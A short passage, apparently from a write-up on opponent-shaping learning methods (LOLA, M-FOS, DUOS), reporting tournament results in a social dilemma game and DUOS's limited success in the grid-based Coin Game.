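| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.03 |

LOLA finished second against other methods, so its simple assumption about the opponent still works fairly well in this game. The M-FOS entrant had trained only against naive learners, which may explain why it exploits others but fails against a copy of itself. A version of M-FOS that also trained against other M-FOS learners scored slightly above DUOS in games between copies.

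The naive learner in the tournament learned faster than any that DUOS had met in training, so DUOS can cope with at least some unfamiliar learning rates. Its success didn't extend to the Coin Game, a version of the dilemma in which players move around a grid collecting coins. There the researchers had to use a more restricted form of the rule, which learned to behave like an ordinary learner that doesn't shape its opponent.
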